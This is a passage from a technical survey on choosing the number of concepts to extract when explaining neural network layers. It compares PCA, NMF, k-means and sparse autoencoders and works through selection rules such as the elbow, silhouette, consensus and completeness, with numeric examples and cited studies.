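| 2 | {0, 4}, {6, 10} | 2, 8 | 16 |
| 3 | {0}, {4, 6}, {10} | 0, 5, 10 | 2 |
| 4 | {0}, {4}, {6}, {10} | 0, 4, 6, 10 | 0 |

The points 4 and 6 are in different clusters when two clusters are requested, but in the same cluster when three are requested. The analyst therefore cannot get the three clusters by splitting the two. If she had named the two clusters "weak" and "strong", neither name would fit {4, 6}, which contains one point from each.

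Solutions are nested if every cluster at a larger k lies inside a single cluster at a smaller k. An analyst can require nesting, but this reduces accuracy. For the points 0, 4, 6 and 10, splitting one of the best two clusters gives an error of 8 at k = 3, four times the lowest possible. Merging two of the best three gives {0, 4, 6} and {10}, with an error of 18.7 at k = 2, only 17% above the lowest possible.

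In *The Price of Hierarchical Clustering*, Arutyunova and Röglin (2022) defined the "price of hierarchy" as the smallest factor for which every data set has a nested sequence that stays within that factor of the best solution at every k. When clusterings are judged by the radius of their largest cluster, they proved that this factor is exactly 4 if each centre has to be a point in the cluster, and about 5.83 if it can lie anywhere. For k-median, which sums distances instead of squared distances, Nikoleit, Anand and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Art of Being Difficult* that the factor is at least 1.618. They had a language model write and revise programs that generate difficult data sets, then simplified a promising program by hand. The best known upper limit for k-median is 16.

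These are worst cases, and neither objective is the squared error that k-means minimizes. They show that nesting can make the clustering much worse, but not how much worse it would be on a real layer.

### Why PCA keeps its concepts and NMF does not

PCA builds its dictionary one vector at a time. Each new vector is the direction that accounts for the most remaining variation, so adding a vector leaves the first k unchanged. NMF fits all its vectors together and finds a new balance among them every time k increases, as Zhang, Miller and colleagues (2020) note in *Improving Interpretability of CNN Models Using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, the first version of their paper on Invertible Concept-based Explanations (ICE).

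In the earlier example of stripes and grass, suppose half of the patches have the activation (2, 0, 1), pure stripes, and half have (0, 2, 1), pure grass. With k = 1, NMF returns the direction (1, 1, 1), a blend that matches none of the patches. With k = 2, it returns stripes and grass instead. PCA without mean subtraction also starts with (1, 1, 1), but at k = 2 it keeps this vector and adds the direction (1, −1, 0). The two vectors rebuild every patch perfectly, since stripes are their sum and grass is their difference. However, the dictionary still contains the blend, which was the best choice only while k was too small.

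In this simple case, the NMF blend is at least a combination of the two concepts that replace it. Zhang, Lu and Marron (2013) show in *Nested Nonnegative Cone Analysis* that this isn't always true. For six points in three dimensions, the best single NMF direction lay at an angle of 4.96 degrees to the plane spanned by the best two. They conjecture that this angle can be far larger in higher dimensions, and the activations of real networks often have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Their alternative method makes the solutions nested by starting with the largest k and working down, approximating the previous solution at each step instead of the original data.

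PCA's concepts stay the same when k changes only if the data also stay the same. Fel and colleagues found PCA the least stable of the three methods across data samples, on ResNet50 and two other networks. An analyst who uses PCA to keep concepts consistent as k changes may therefore get different concepts from a new sample.

The concepts extracted at two values of k may also differ for reasons unrelated to k. *Algorithms, Initializations, and Convergence for the Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2014) points out that the same NMF algorithm can return different factors after a slight change in its parameters. It is therefore worth running the extraction several times at the same k before comparing the results with those at another k. Differences between runs affect interventions as well as the naming of concepts. Squires and Ravikumar note that if two runs return different concepts, the same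 intervention, such as switching off a concept to make a model forget something, will change the activations differently.

### Too few concepts and too many

When k is too small, unrelated patterns have to share a concept. No input lies at the single centre of 5 in the four-point example, and the (1, 1, 1) vector mixes stripes with grass. Someone looking at the patches behind such a concept might wrongly conclude that the network does not distinguish the two patterns. The network does separate them, but the dictionary has too few concepts to do so.

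Too large a k can cause several problems, including near-duplicate concepts, such as the three ocean surfaces that ACE returned for one class. Zhang and colleagues explain how k-means can produce these even when a layer represents a pattern in one consistent direction. For example, faint stripes might have the activation (2, 0, 1) and strong stripes (6, 0, 3). These activations have the same direction but are far apart, so k-means with enough clusters will separate them. NMF can represent both with one concept and coefficients of 1 and 3.

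Extra clusters may also form around a few unusual inputs, or around a background that appears in one image. *Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)* (2023), which presents an alternative to ACE, counts a concept as valid if it has more than three samples. In its comparison, the best ACE run returned ten valid concepts on average, half of them meaningful. Two of the SPACE runs returned a single concept, which was meaningful. Those runs had a higher share of meaningful concepts, but ACE found about five to SPACE's one, so the better choice depends on how much the analyst minds discarding meaningless concepts.

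Large values of k can also make the concepts depend on the random seed. For example, if k-means divides four evenly spaced points, 0, 2, 4 and 6, into three clusters, joining the first two points, the middle two or the last two gives the same error of 2. The result therefore depends on the starting positions of the cluster centres. The same can happen in a real layer when k exceeds the number of well-separated groups and k-means has to split a continuous one.

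Two studies of text models suggest that task performance is a poor indicator of these problems. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) tests 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 concepts. Classification performance hardly changed, but the concepts became less meaningful and less distinct above 20. Even at 20, the paper claims with confidence only that more than half of the concepts are meaningful.

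*Rationalization through Concepts* (2021) builds the concepts into the model during training, so it is not a test of extraction from a finished network, but the pattern is similar. The model, ConRAT, predicts ratings from beer reviews, and the paper compares its concepts with the aspects that people had marked in the text. These are the results in one of two settings:

| Concepts requested | Accuracy (%) | Agreement with human-marked aspects (F score) |
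|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90.95 | 41.37 |
| 10 | 91.35 | 44.86 |
| 20 | 90.24 | 32.84 |

Accuracy varies by about one point, while agreement rises and then drops by more than a quarter. Part of the drop may come from ConRAT always keeping only the five concepts that differ most from one another. With 20 to choose from, these may be odd ones that people would not have marked.

### What the ICE experiments measured

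Zhang and colleagues judged ICE, which uses NMF, by its fidelity and interpretability. Fidelity, one way to measure completeness, is how little the network's output changes when the rebuilt activations replace the real ones. Interpretability is whether people can recognise the concepts.

The fidelity experiments used concepts extracted from the last convolutional stage of ResNet50, separately for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They compared NMF, PCA and k-means, with the number of concepts, k, going from 5 to 50 in steps of 5. They measured how often the predicted class matched the original prediction, and how far the correct class's score was from its original value.

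Fidelity improved with the number of concepts, k, for all three methods. PCA did best at every k. NMF came close at small k but fell further behind as k grew, and k-means did worst. Some improvement is almost guaranteed because more vectors leave a smaller remainder, so this improvement doesn't show that the additional concepts are recognisable to a person.

To measure interpretability, the team ran an online study with 157 people. Each participant saw an image with one region highlighted and had to pick the matching concept from five candidates, each illustrated by five example images. Guessing would give 20% accuracy, and the team excluded anyone who scored below that. They set k to 10 and drew the candidates from the five concepts with the highest weights.

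| Network and images | NMF | K-means | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet50, bird species | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

NMF clearly beat PCA in all three cases, but its lead over k-means was statistically significant only for Inception-V3. PCA, the method with the highest fidelity, therefore had the least recognisable concepts. On the ImageNet pictures, the participants didn't seem to notice. With ResNet50, they were right about half as often with PCA as with NMF, yet reported similar confidence in their answers (78.3% for PCA and 77.7% for NMF). On the bird pictures, confidence was clearly lower for PCA, at 61.1% against 79.5% for NMF. Since confidence tracked accuracy in only one of the three cases, testing people's understanding is safer than asking whether they feel they understand.

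The team measured fidelity at ten values of k but interpretability at only one, so their results cannot show which k is best or whether people would recognise concepts at k = 50 less often. They argue that the last layer needs the fewest concepts for a given fidelity. Neural collapse makes this plausible, but they used only the last convolutional stage of each network and did not compare layers.

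### How k changes importance rankings

Suppose a classifier's score for "husky" comes from two concepts, fur (contributing 0.6) and snow (0.4). The analyst raises k from 2 to 3, and fur splits into "fur on the face" (0.35) and "fur on the back" (0.25). Snow still contributes 0.4 but is now the most important concept, even though the model and the total score are unchanged. An analyst checking whether the model relies on backgrounds would probably be concerned by the second result but not the first.

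A good importance score doesn't prevent this, because even the scores that are optimal at the penultimate layer rank only the concepts the analyst supplies. Removing fur lowers the score most in the first dictionary and removing snow lowers it most in the second, and each ranking is correct for its own dictionary.

TCAV scores measure how often a concept raises the class score, not how much it contributes. If a concept splits into two that point in nearly the same direction, both will have about the same TCAV score as the original. Splitting a high-scoring concept therefore fills the top of the list with near-duplicates and pushes other concepts down. With contributions that add up, the original's contribution is divided between the two, so other concepts move up.

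Importance can also shift even when no concept splits cleanly in two. In the four-point example, suppose a cluster's importance is its share of the points. At k = 2, each cluster has half the points. At k = 3, {4, 6} has half and the other two have a quarter each, so the most important concept is one that did not exist at k = 2.

Importance cut-offs make the effect larger. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) extracted up to 500 concepts from text classifiers but showed only those whose normalised importance exceeded 0.05 for at least one class. A concept with an importance of 0.08 would be shown, but if a larger k split it into two concepts of 0.04 each, neither would be.

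Researchers who study the importance of input features, such as a person's age or education, have met the same problem. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, removed a column that repeated education as a number, because keeping it "would split one piece of information across two columns" and distort the rankings. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) changes how age is encoded by sorting it into ranges, and finds that for some people age is then no longer the most important feature.

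In Patel's main experiment, by contrast, the ranking of features was largely stable. A random forest predicted whether 120 people in a census data set had high incomes, and Patel replaced each person's age with the midpoint of a range. SHAP, which divides a prediction among the input features, gave age a noticeably different value in all six versions of the test, but the order of the features barely changed and the top three stayed the same. This doesn't contradict the husky example, because age remained a single feature throughout. It suggests that rankings can withstand moderate changes in individual scores, and that dividing one item into several is a greater risk to them.

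A simple precaution is to add up the contributions of closely related concepts before ranking them. In the husky example, this restores fur's contribution to 0.6. The sums are exact at the penultimate layer, but the analyst still has to decide which concepts belong together, and should do so before seeing how each grouping affects the ranking.

### One class at a time or all classes together

The effect of k also depends on which images are used for extraction. ACE and ICE normally extract concepts from one class at a time. Poché and colleagues instead pool all the classes and extract one shared dictionary. Zhang and colleagues also let the analyst pool only the classes being compared, such as cat and dog when asking why a picture is a cat and not a dog.

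When concepts are extracted separately for each class, they all describe differences within that class, so a small k can reveal a good deal of detail. But at 10 concepts per class, ImageNet's 1,000 classes give 10,000 concept vectors, almost five times the 2,048 numbers in an activation at ResNet50's penultimate layer. Many of these vectors are probably repeats. Grass, for example, may appear in the dictionaries for dogs, cows and lawnmowers as three slightly different vectors. The analyst has to match these vectors before checking whether the network uses grass in the same way for all three classes.

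A shared dictionary needs only one vector for grass and allows a direct comparison of its importance across classes. Pooling the classes can also help PCA find the dog's head, which it can miss within one class, because many of the pooled images lack the head and its presence therefore varies. Fel and colleagues similarly suggest that PCA's requirement that vectors be at right angles, a poor fit for the tightly grouped activations of one class, may be useful for studying all classes at once.

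The drawback of pooling classes is that the same k concepts must cover the differences between all of them. Mutahar and Miller (2022), in *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree*, measured this on bird species. They pooled 4 to 14 classes, extracted 5 to 30 concepts with NMF from the last convolutional stage of ResNet50, and averaged the results for each setting over ten groups of classes. They then classified the images with ICE's linear model, which uses the network's final weights, and with a decision tree trained on the concept scores.

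With only five concepts, the linear model's agreement with the network fell sharply, especially with more classes, and at worst was 20% or lower. The decision tree's agreement stayed above 50% even in those cases. Five concepts evidently kept more information about the classes than the linear model could use, so low fidelity in ICE doesn't prove that the dictionary has lost the distinction between classes. Over all settings, though, the linear model agreed with the network more often than the tree did, 88.9% of the time against 78.7%.

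For both models, agreement levelled off at about 15 concepts, but that number is not a general recommendation. With 14 classes, it is roughly one concept per class, which may be enough to reproduce the network's decisions while revealing little more than the class labels. Neural collapse makes this a real possibility so close to the output. To see parts and textures, the analyst would need a larger shared dictionary or a separate one for each class.

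A sensible k for one class therefore doesn't carry over to many. Keeping 10 concepts for 14 classes leaves less than one per class, while allowing 10 for each class gives 140 and counts shared patterns repeatedly. If 4 of each class's 10 concepts are common to all 14 classes, the shared dictionary needs 4 + 14 × 6 = 88. The analyst rarely knows the overlap in advance, and so has to choose k again for the pooled data. Each explanation can still be short with a large dictionary, because the analyst can extract hundreds of concepts and show only the few that matter for the class in question, as Poché and colleagues do.

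## Rules for setting the number of concepts

Under most rules for choosing the number of concepts, k, the analyst runs the extraction at several values and scores each result. The score may measure how tightly the activations group, how reliably the same concepts return, how well the concepts preserve the model's predictions, or how much they help a reader. The rules often disagree because a k that does well on one of these measures can do badly on another.

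### The elbow, the silhouette and the gap

To use the elbow rule, the analyst plots the reconstruction error against k and looks for the point where the curve bends from steep to flat. The rule assumes that each real concept removes a lot of error and each unnecessary one only a little. For the four activations 0, 4, 6 and 10, the error is 52, 16, 2 and 0 as k goes from 1 to 4. It drops by 36, then 14, then 2, so the sharpest bend is at k = 2. But two clusters account for only 69% of the variation and three for 96%, so an analyst who wanted at least 90% would choose three. On a logarithmic scale the curve never flattens, because the error falls by a factor of about 3, then 8, and finally to zero.

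Even data without any groups can seem to have an elbow. The PCA version of the elbow plot is the "scree plot", which shows how much variation each successive component explains. Owen and Perry (2009) call it quite unreliable in *Bi-cross-validation of the SVD and the nonnegative matrix factorization*, because the plot slopes downwards even if the true variation is the same in every direction.

The silhouette score replaces judgement by eye with a number. For each activation i, let a(i) be its average distance to the other members of its cluster, and b(i) its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. Then

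s(i) = (b(i) − a(i)) / max(a(i), b(i))

The score is close to 1 if the activation is much nearer to its own cluster than to any other, and negative if it is nearer to another cluster. An activation that is alone in its cluster gets 0 by convention. The analyst picks the k with the highest average. For the four points, the calculation goes as follows:

| Point | k = 2: a, b and score | k = 3: a, b and score |
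|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4, 8, 0.5 | alone, 0 |
| 4 | 4, 4, 0 | 2, 4, 0.5 |
| 6 | 4, 4, 0 | 2, 4, 0.5 |
| 10 | 4, 8, 0.5 | alone, 0 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The silhouette score therefore gives no basis for choosing between two clusters and three. The tie depends on the convention for scoring points that are alone in their cluster. Leaving those points out of the average would raise the score for k = 3 to 0.5.

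With more data, exact ties are rare, but the silhouette is often higher for coarse groups. For example, the eight activations 0, 1, 4, 5, 20, 21, 24 and 25 form four close pairs. The average silhouette is 0.75 for the four pairs but 0.85 for two clusters of four, because the two halves are so far apart. The same could easily happen if an analyst pools several classes near the output of a classifier, where neural collapse has moved the classes far apart. The number of clusters with the highest silhouette might then just be the number of classes.

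The silhouette also needs every activation to belong to exactly one cluster, which suits k-means but not NMF, where one patch can contain both stripes and grass. Its b(i) term requires a second cluster, so the silhouette cannot show that a single concept would be enough.

The gap statistic can. It compares the clustering error with the error on data that have no groups. The analyst generates several random data sets by spreading the same number of points evenly over the range of the real activations, and clusters each one into k groups. If W is the squared error on the real data and W* the squared error on a random set, then

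Gap(k) = average of log W*(k) − log W(k)

A large gap means the real activations cluster more tightly than evenly spread ones. The usual rule is to choose the smallest k whose gap is at least the gap at k + 1 minus a margin for the randomness of the simulation.

The gap statistic's weakness is that it compares the activations with evenly spread points. After a ReLU, an activation has many zeros and a few large values, so even a single continuous pattern looks nothing like an even spread. The gap may then keep growing with k although the layer contains no separate groups. A different reference would give a different answer, so instead of choosing k directly, the analyst has to choose what data without groups would look like.

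### Checking whether the same groups return

NMF starts from random numbers and can end at a different solution each time. *Metagenes and molecular pattern discovery using matrix factorization* (Brunet, Tamayo and colleagues, 2004) uses this variation to choose k. It applies NMF to reduce measurements of thousands of genes to a few "metagenes", which play the same role as concepts. If k suits the data, different runs should group the samples in the same way.

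The procedure, applied to activations, is:

1. Run NMF many times at the same k from different random starts.
2. In each run, assign every activation to the concept with the largest coefficient.
3. For each pair of activations, record the share of runs that put them in the same group. These shares form the consensus matrix.
4. Measure how consistent the matrix is, and repeat for other values of k.

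When the grouping is stable, nearly every pair of activations is grouped together in almost all runs or almost none. For example, k-means can divide the activations 0, 2, 4 and 6 into three clusters in three equally good ways. If the runs are spread equally over these solutions, each pair of neighbours is grouped together in a third of the runs. With two clusters, the best solution is always {0, 2} and {4, 6}, so each pair is grouped together in every run or in none.

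Analysts usually summarize the consensus matrix with the cophenetic correlation coefficient. They build a tree by joining the activations that are most often grouped together, then correlate the distances within the tree with the distances implied by the matrix. Perfect consensus gives a coefficient of 1. According to *A flexible R package for nonnegative matrix factorization*, Brunet and colleagues choose the smallest k at which the coefficient starts to fall. The package's documentation describes 30 to 50 runs as sufficient, while the review *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* recommends 50 to 200.

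A high coefficient at a small k is not strong evidence for that k, because shuffled data might produce one too. *Whole transcriptome profiling of patient-derived xenograft models*, a study of human tumours grown in mice, therefore runs NMF from 50 random starts at each k from 2 to 11, on both the real measurements and a shuffled copy, and picks the k with the largest difference between the two coefficients. This gave nine groups for the human genes and five for the mouse genes. This is the same idea as the gap statistic, but shuffling keeps the data's actual values, so the comparison is fairer for activations with many zeros.

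For concept extraction, the bigger problem is that consensus considers only the largest coefficient. The patch of a zebra's leg in a meadow, with coefficients of 3 for stripes and 1 for grass, counts as stripes in every run, even if the grass concept is different each time. The consensus matrix also has an entry for every pair of activations, which would be 256 million entries for the 16,000 images per class that Fel and colleagues used.

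Fel and colleagues' stability score compares the concept vectors themselves. To compute it, they pair up the concepts from different subsets of 1,000 images so that the total similarity is as high as possible, and measure the cosine between the paired vectors. The order of the methods on ResNet50 also holds for two other image classifiers (lower is more stable):

| Method | EfficientNetV2 | ResNet50 | MobileNetV2 |
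|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| NMF | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| PCA | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.43 |

The differences between methods are therefore probably not specific to one architecture. An analyst can also compute the score at each k and look for where stability drops.

Part of the k-means advantage may come from how the score works. Cluster centres within one class all contain the class's average activation, so they point in similar directions even when they represent different patterns. For example, centres at (11, 9) and (9, 11) have a cosine of 0.98. It therefore helps to check how similar a dictionary's different concepts are to each other before calling it stable. If they are nearly as similar as the matched pairs, a high score is weak evidence that the same concepts returned.

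Repeatable concepts can also be too coarse. In the example with four close pairs, the two broad clusters would appear in every run, and an analyst who stopped there would miss the pairs. With k = 1, consensus is always perfect. A better rule is to take the largest k that is still stable, although this can also miss a rare concept that appears in only some subsets of the data.

### Predicting numbers the method has not seen

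Cross-validation is the standard way to find out whether a statistical model is too complicated. The analyst fits the model to some of the data and tests it on the rest. Holding out some activations does not work well here, because the analyst has to fit the coefficients of the held-out activations to the same numbers she is trying to predict. With PCA, every additional vector then reduces the error, even if the vector is useless.

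Owen and Perry avoid this by holding out rows and columns together, a method they call bi-cross-validation. They divide the matrix of activations into four blocks:

| | Held-out columns | Other columns |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out rows | A | B |
| Other rows | C | D |

They find the best approximation of D with k concepts, written D(k), and predict the hidden block as

A ≈ B D(k)⁺ C

where ⁺ denotes the pseudo-inverse, the closest thing to an inverse for a matrix that may not have one. D(k) and C show how the held-out columns relate to the others, and B shows which concepts are present in the held-out rows. The analyst repeats this until every entry has been in the hidden block once, adds up the squared errors, and picks the k with the lowest total.

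Suppose a striped patch has the activation (4, 0, 2), a grassy one has (0, 2, 1), and a mixed one has (6, 2, 4). The analyst hides the last number of the mixed patch. D then contains the first two numbers of the striped and grassy patches. With k = 1, the approximation of D keeps only the stripes, and the prediction is 6/4 × 2 = 3. With k = 2, it also keeps the grass, and the prediction is 3 + 2/2 × 1 = 4, which is correct. With noisy data, the prediction gets worse again once additional concepts start to fit the noise.

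Owen and Perry extend the method from the singular value decomposition (PCA without mean subtraction) to NMF. Small hidden blocks tend to give too many concepts and large ones too few. Hiding half of the rows and half of the columns worked well in their simulations.

The method can miss a rare concept entirely. Owen and Perry give the extreme case of a matrix with a single nonzero entry. When that entry is in the hidden block, the remaining data are all zeros, so using one concept predicts the block no better than using none. They regard this as useful robustness, since one odd value should perhaps not count as a pattern. But it is a drawback for an analyst looking for a rare pattern, such as a mark that one scanner leaves on a few images.

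A more basic difficulty is that the mathematical analysis of bi-cross-validation in *Cross-Validation for Unsupervised Learning (2009)* assumes the data consist of a simple signal plus noise. But the activation for a given input is normally fixed, and whatever the first k concepts leave out is more of what the network has computed, not measurement error. The prediction may therefore keep improving until k is far larger than anyone could read through. In that case, the result tells us about the layer but doesn't help us choose a dictionary for people to read.

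### Preserving the model's predictions

None of these rules takes into account what the network does with its activations. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, therefore measure completeness by how accurate the model remains when it receives only the concepts:

η = (accuracy from the concepts − chance) / (accuracy of the model − chance)

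To measure the accuracy from the concepts, a small network is trained to convert the concept scores back into an activation, which then passes through the remaining layers of the original model. A completeness of 1 means the concepts preserve the model's full accuracy. For a classifier of film reviews with 90% accuracy, four concepts had a completeness of 0.97. Since chance is 50% for two classes, this corresponds to an accuracy of about 89%.

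An analyst can turn this into a rule by increasing k until completeness reaches a target. Yeh and colleagues plot completeness against k, but they set k directly in their experiments. In a test with artificial images, for instance, they knew that exactly five shapes mattered and asked each method for five concepts. Participants identified all five shapes from the concepts of the team's own method, and about three to four from those of ACE, k-means and PCA. This is good evidence that the method works at the right k, but it does not test whether an analyst using the completeness curve would have chosen five.

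Yeh and colleagues also give an example in which the completeness curve is misleading. Suppose that each of several concepts is present in half of the inputs, independently of the others, and that the model answers "yes" when an odd number of them are present. Someone who knows about all but one of the concepts can only guess the answer, so completeness stays at 0 until the last concept is added and then jumps to 1. An analyst who stopped because the curve was flat would wrongly conclude that none of the concepts mattered. Real classifiers are unlikely to be this extreme, but a flat stretch is weak evidence that no more concepts are needed.

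Low completeness does not always mean that k is too small. *GCExplainer* (2021), which extracts concepts from graph neural networks, reports a completeness of 0.71 and a model accuracy of 0.87 on Mutagenicity, a dataset of molecules, and concludes that k must be increased. On BA-Community, an artificial dataset, completeness was 0.68 and accuracy was 0.99, but *GCExplainer* attributes the low completeness to a common background structure that dominated the concepts. More clusters might just divide that background further, so the analyst has to look at the concepts to tell the two problems apart.

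When a task has few classes, high completeness can be too easy to reach. *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* compares five extraction methods on seven language models, with 20 concepts each and at most four classes per task. Averaged over the tasks, every method's concepts recovered between 89% and 99.8% of the models' predictions. Independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for statistically independent directions, recovered 99.5% for the model BERT, but the sentences sharing a concept were hardly more alike than random ones. A sparse autoencoder adapted to classification recovered 97.7% and had by far the most coherent concepts. Both would have met a 90% target. The paper more sensibly treats completeness as a minimum, requiring at least 80% and then tuning the other settings for coherence and for the concepts' effect on predictions.

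Training a network to convert concepts back into activations also takes time. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) shows that this training is unnecessary in the simplest case, where one concept is either present or absent and the prediction is yes or no. The best possible accuracy then follows from how often the model predicts yes with and without the concept.

*Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* avoids the training in another way, by computing completeness from the weights of the final linear layer. MCD treats a concept as a subspace that can have many dimensions, not a single direction. It clusters the activations so that each cluster lies close to a subspace, and applies PCA to each cluster to find the subspace's main directions. For a class with weight vector w, completeness is

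η = 1 − |w⊥|² / |w|²

where w⊥ is the part of w that lies outside all of the concepts. The method adds concepts until η reaches a target, which the paper sets to 0.5.

In the zebra example, the weights were (1, −0.5, 0.5), with stripes at (2, 0, 1) and grass at (0, 2, 1). Stripes alone give a completeness of 0.83, and stripes and grass together give 0.97. With a target of 0.5, the analyst would stop after stripes and not learn that grass slightly lowers the zebra score. The formula also ignores how much the activations vary in each direction, so concepts that account for half of the squared weights don't necessarily account for half of the model's decisions.

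For ten ImageNet classes and a version of ResNet50, the MCD paper reports how many concepts per class each method needed to reach 0.5. The last column multiplies the two averages:

| Method | Concepts | Dimensions per concept | Dimensions in total (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCD with subspace clustering | 4.8 | 44.2 | 212 |
| MCD with k-means | 2.7 | 74.7 | 202 |
| PCA | 146.7 | 1 | 147 |

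PCA needed about 30 times as many concepts as MCD with subspace clustering, which the paper presents as evidence that multi-dimensional concepts give more concise explanations. But PCA needed fewer dimensions in total. MCD's explanations are shorter because each concept spans more dimensions, and a subspace with 44 dimensions may include many patterns that a person would want to keep apart. The paper acknowledges that a single very large concept could meet any target, so it also checks how distinct the concepts are. The k-means version needed the fewest concepts, but they were broad and hard to tell apart.

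The results also show that a k that works well for one network can work poorly for another. With five concepts for the class "beach wagon", completeness was 0.89 for the original ResNet50 and 0.49 for a ResNet50 trained with an improved procedure. Averaged over the ten classes, 30 concepts from the newer network were less complete than three from the original. An analyst comparing the two networks has to choose between using the same k for both and matching their completeness.

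### Helping a reader predict the model

Concepts can preserve a model's predictions without helping anyone understand them. ConSim, the evaluation by Poché and colleagues, therefore measures how well a reader can predict a text classifier's output after seeing the concepts. The reader is a language model, which allows far more tests than with people. It first gets a description of the task and, for each important concept, the words that activate it most. In most versions of the test, it also sees 20 texts with the classifier's predictions. It then predicts the classifier's output on 20 new texts. The classifier got half of the 40 texts wrong, so a reader that simply solves the task correctly will not score well.

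The team tried k = 3, 5, 10, 20, 50, 150 and 500. For each data set and extraction method, they chose k on two sets of 40 texts and reported results on five other sets. Using separate sets matters because the best of seven noisy scores is probably too high, and reporting it directly would favour methods that scored well by chance.

The best k in this test of usefulness was "often very high". The team's explanation is that the reader sees only concepts above the 5% importance cut-off, which at most 19 concepts can pass for any one class. The cut-off separates how many concepts to extract from how many to show, which the other rules treat as one question.

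The choice of k is still uncertain because each pair of selection sets contains only 40 texts for scoring predictions. For one classifier and one version of the prompt, an accuracy of 70% would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points, which could easily hide the difference between k = 50 and k = 150. Pooling the results over classifiers and prompts helps only partly, because the texts are often the same. ICA and NMF also ran out of time at some of the largest values of k, so the results do not always cover the full range.

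It is also unclear how far the results apply to people. When the prompts included the real class names, the explanations made no clear difference to GPT-4o-mini, the main language model in the study, apparently because it solved the task without using the concepts. The explanations helped only when the team replaced names such as "surgeon" with labels such as "Class_0". A more capable language model might need the concepts even less. Poché and colleagues acknowledge that there is no proof that people would rank the methods the same way. ConSim is therefore most useful for ruling out values of k that clearly don't work, before testing the remaining ones on people.

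### Extracting too many and pruning

An analyst can also extract more concepts than needed and remove the excess afterwards. ACE does this with its 25 clusters per class. Yeh and colleagues extracted 70 concepts from a classifier of 50 animal species and removed one of each pair whose vectors had a dot product above 0.95, which left 53. The adapted sparse autoencoder in the text-classification study starts with a large dictionary and trains a classifier on a small part of it, so that task-relevant concepts collect there.

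This approach is less likely to force unrelated patterns into one concept. But the number of concepts that remain depends on the pruning threshold, which replaces k, and can also depend on the order of removal. Suppose three concept vectors lie in a plane at 0, 15 and 30 degrees. Neighbouring vectors have a dot product of 0.97 and count as duplicates, while the outer two have a dot product of 0.87 and do not. Removing the middle vector first leaves two concepts, whereas removing the outer ones leaves one.

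Pruning by importance can remove every piece of a split concept unless the analyst first merges similar concepts. Measuring completeness before and after pruning also helps check whether the discarded concepts were superfluous.

### Methods that infer the number

Some methods return a number of concepts without asking for one. They still need another setting that largely determines the answer.

One example is DBSCAN, a density-based clustering method that the ACE paper tried. It joins activations that lie within a chosen radius of each other and leaves out isolated ones. Suppose each cluster needs at least two members. For the earlier activations 0, 4, 6 and 10, a radius of 3 gives the single cluster {4, 6} and discards the other two points, while a radius of 4 puts all four in one cluster. No radius gives the two clusters that k-means finds. In a real layer, the same radius also has to suit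 both common patterns, whose activations are densely packed, and rare ones, whose activations are spread out.

Bayesian methods instead use a prior, an assumption made before seeing the data about which numbers are likely. A Dirichlet process mixture, for instance, allows any number of clusters, and a setting, α, controls how readily new ones appear. For the roughly 7,250 image segments that ACE produces per class, the expected number of clusters under the prior is about 9 if α is 1 and about 37 if α is 5. Fitting the model to the data can change this number, but the change may not reflect how many patterns there are. For example, a model that assumes bell-shaped clusters may need several to describe one pattern with a long tail.

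For PCA, Owen and Perry describe a Bayesian method that Thomas Minka published in 2000. It picks the k that makes the data most probable, assuming that the data are Gaussian and vary equally in all directions beyond the first k. It did best in Minka's simulations. But activations after a ReLU are not Gaussian, so those results may not hold for them.

For sparse autoencoders, where k can reach the tens of thousands, researchers also use description length to choose k. Description length measures how compactly the dictionary and coefficients together encode the activations.

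### Combining the rules

The rules measure different things, so it makes more sense to use them to narrow down k than to look for the one right rule. Completeness can set a lower limit, because a dictionary that loses most of the model's predictions cannot explain them. Stability can set an upper limit, because there is little point in naming concepts that do not reappear when the extraction is rerun. Between the limits, the choice depends on how much detail the reader needs. If the lower limit is above the upper one, no k satisfies both, and the analyst should try another layer or method. Whichever rule she uses, she should choose k on different data from the data she uses to report results.

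| Rule | Aim | Known failure |
|---|---|---|
| Elbow | Stop when more concepts barely reduce the error | The bend depends on the scale, or there is none |
| Silhouette | Compact, well-separated clusters | Favours coarse groups; cannot evaluate k = 1 or mixed patches |
| Gap statistic | Tighter clusters than in data without groups | Depends on what the random data look like |
| Consensus | The same groups in every run | Ignores all but the largest coefficient; can be too coarse |
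| Matching across data subsets | The same concept vectors from different samples | Similar vectors look stable even when wrongly matched; can be too coarse |
| Held-out entries | Predict hidden numbers in the activations | Misses rare concepts; treats unexplained activity as noise |
| Completeness target | Preserve the model's predictions | Easy to reach with few classes; can stay flat until the last concept |
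| Prediction by a reader | Help someone anticipate the model | Noisy, and language models may not behave like people |
| Extracting too many and pruning | Avoid blends, then remove duplicates | The threshold replaces k; split concepts can disappear |
| Inferring k | Let the data determine the number | The prior or density threshold replaces k |

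## Dictionary size and sparsity in sparse autoencoders

In a sparse autoencoder, granularity depends on the dictionary size, k, and on how many of its entries are active (have a nonzero coefficient) for one input. In the blood-cell study CytoSAE, the sparsity penalty, which controls the number of active entries, mattered far more than the dictionary size.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

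A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder turns an activation a into k coefficients, and the decoder uses the coefficients to rebuild the activation:

u = ReLU(Wa + c)

â = Vu + b

The columns of V are the dictionary entries, each with length one. Training adjusts W, V and the constants b and c to minimise the average of

‖a − â‖² + λ(u₁ + u₂ + … + u_k)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty. A larger λ leaves fewer dictionary entries active. If the entries' length were not fixed, training could reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking the coefficients and lengthening the entries.

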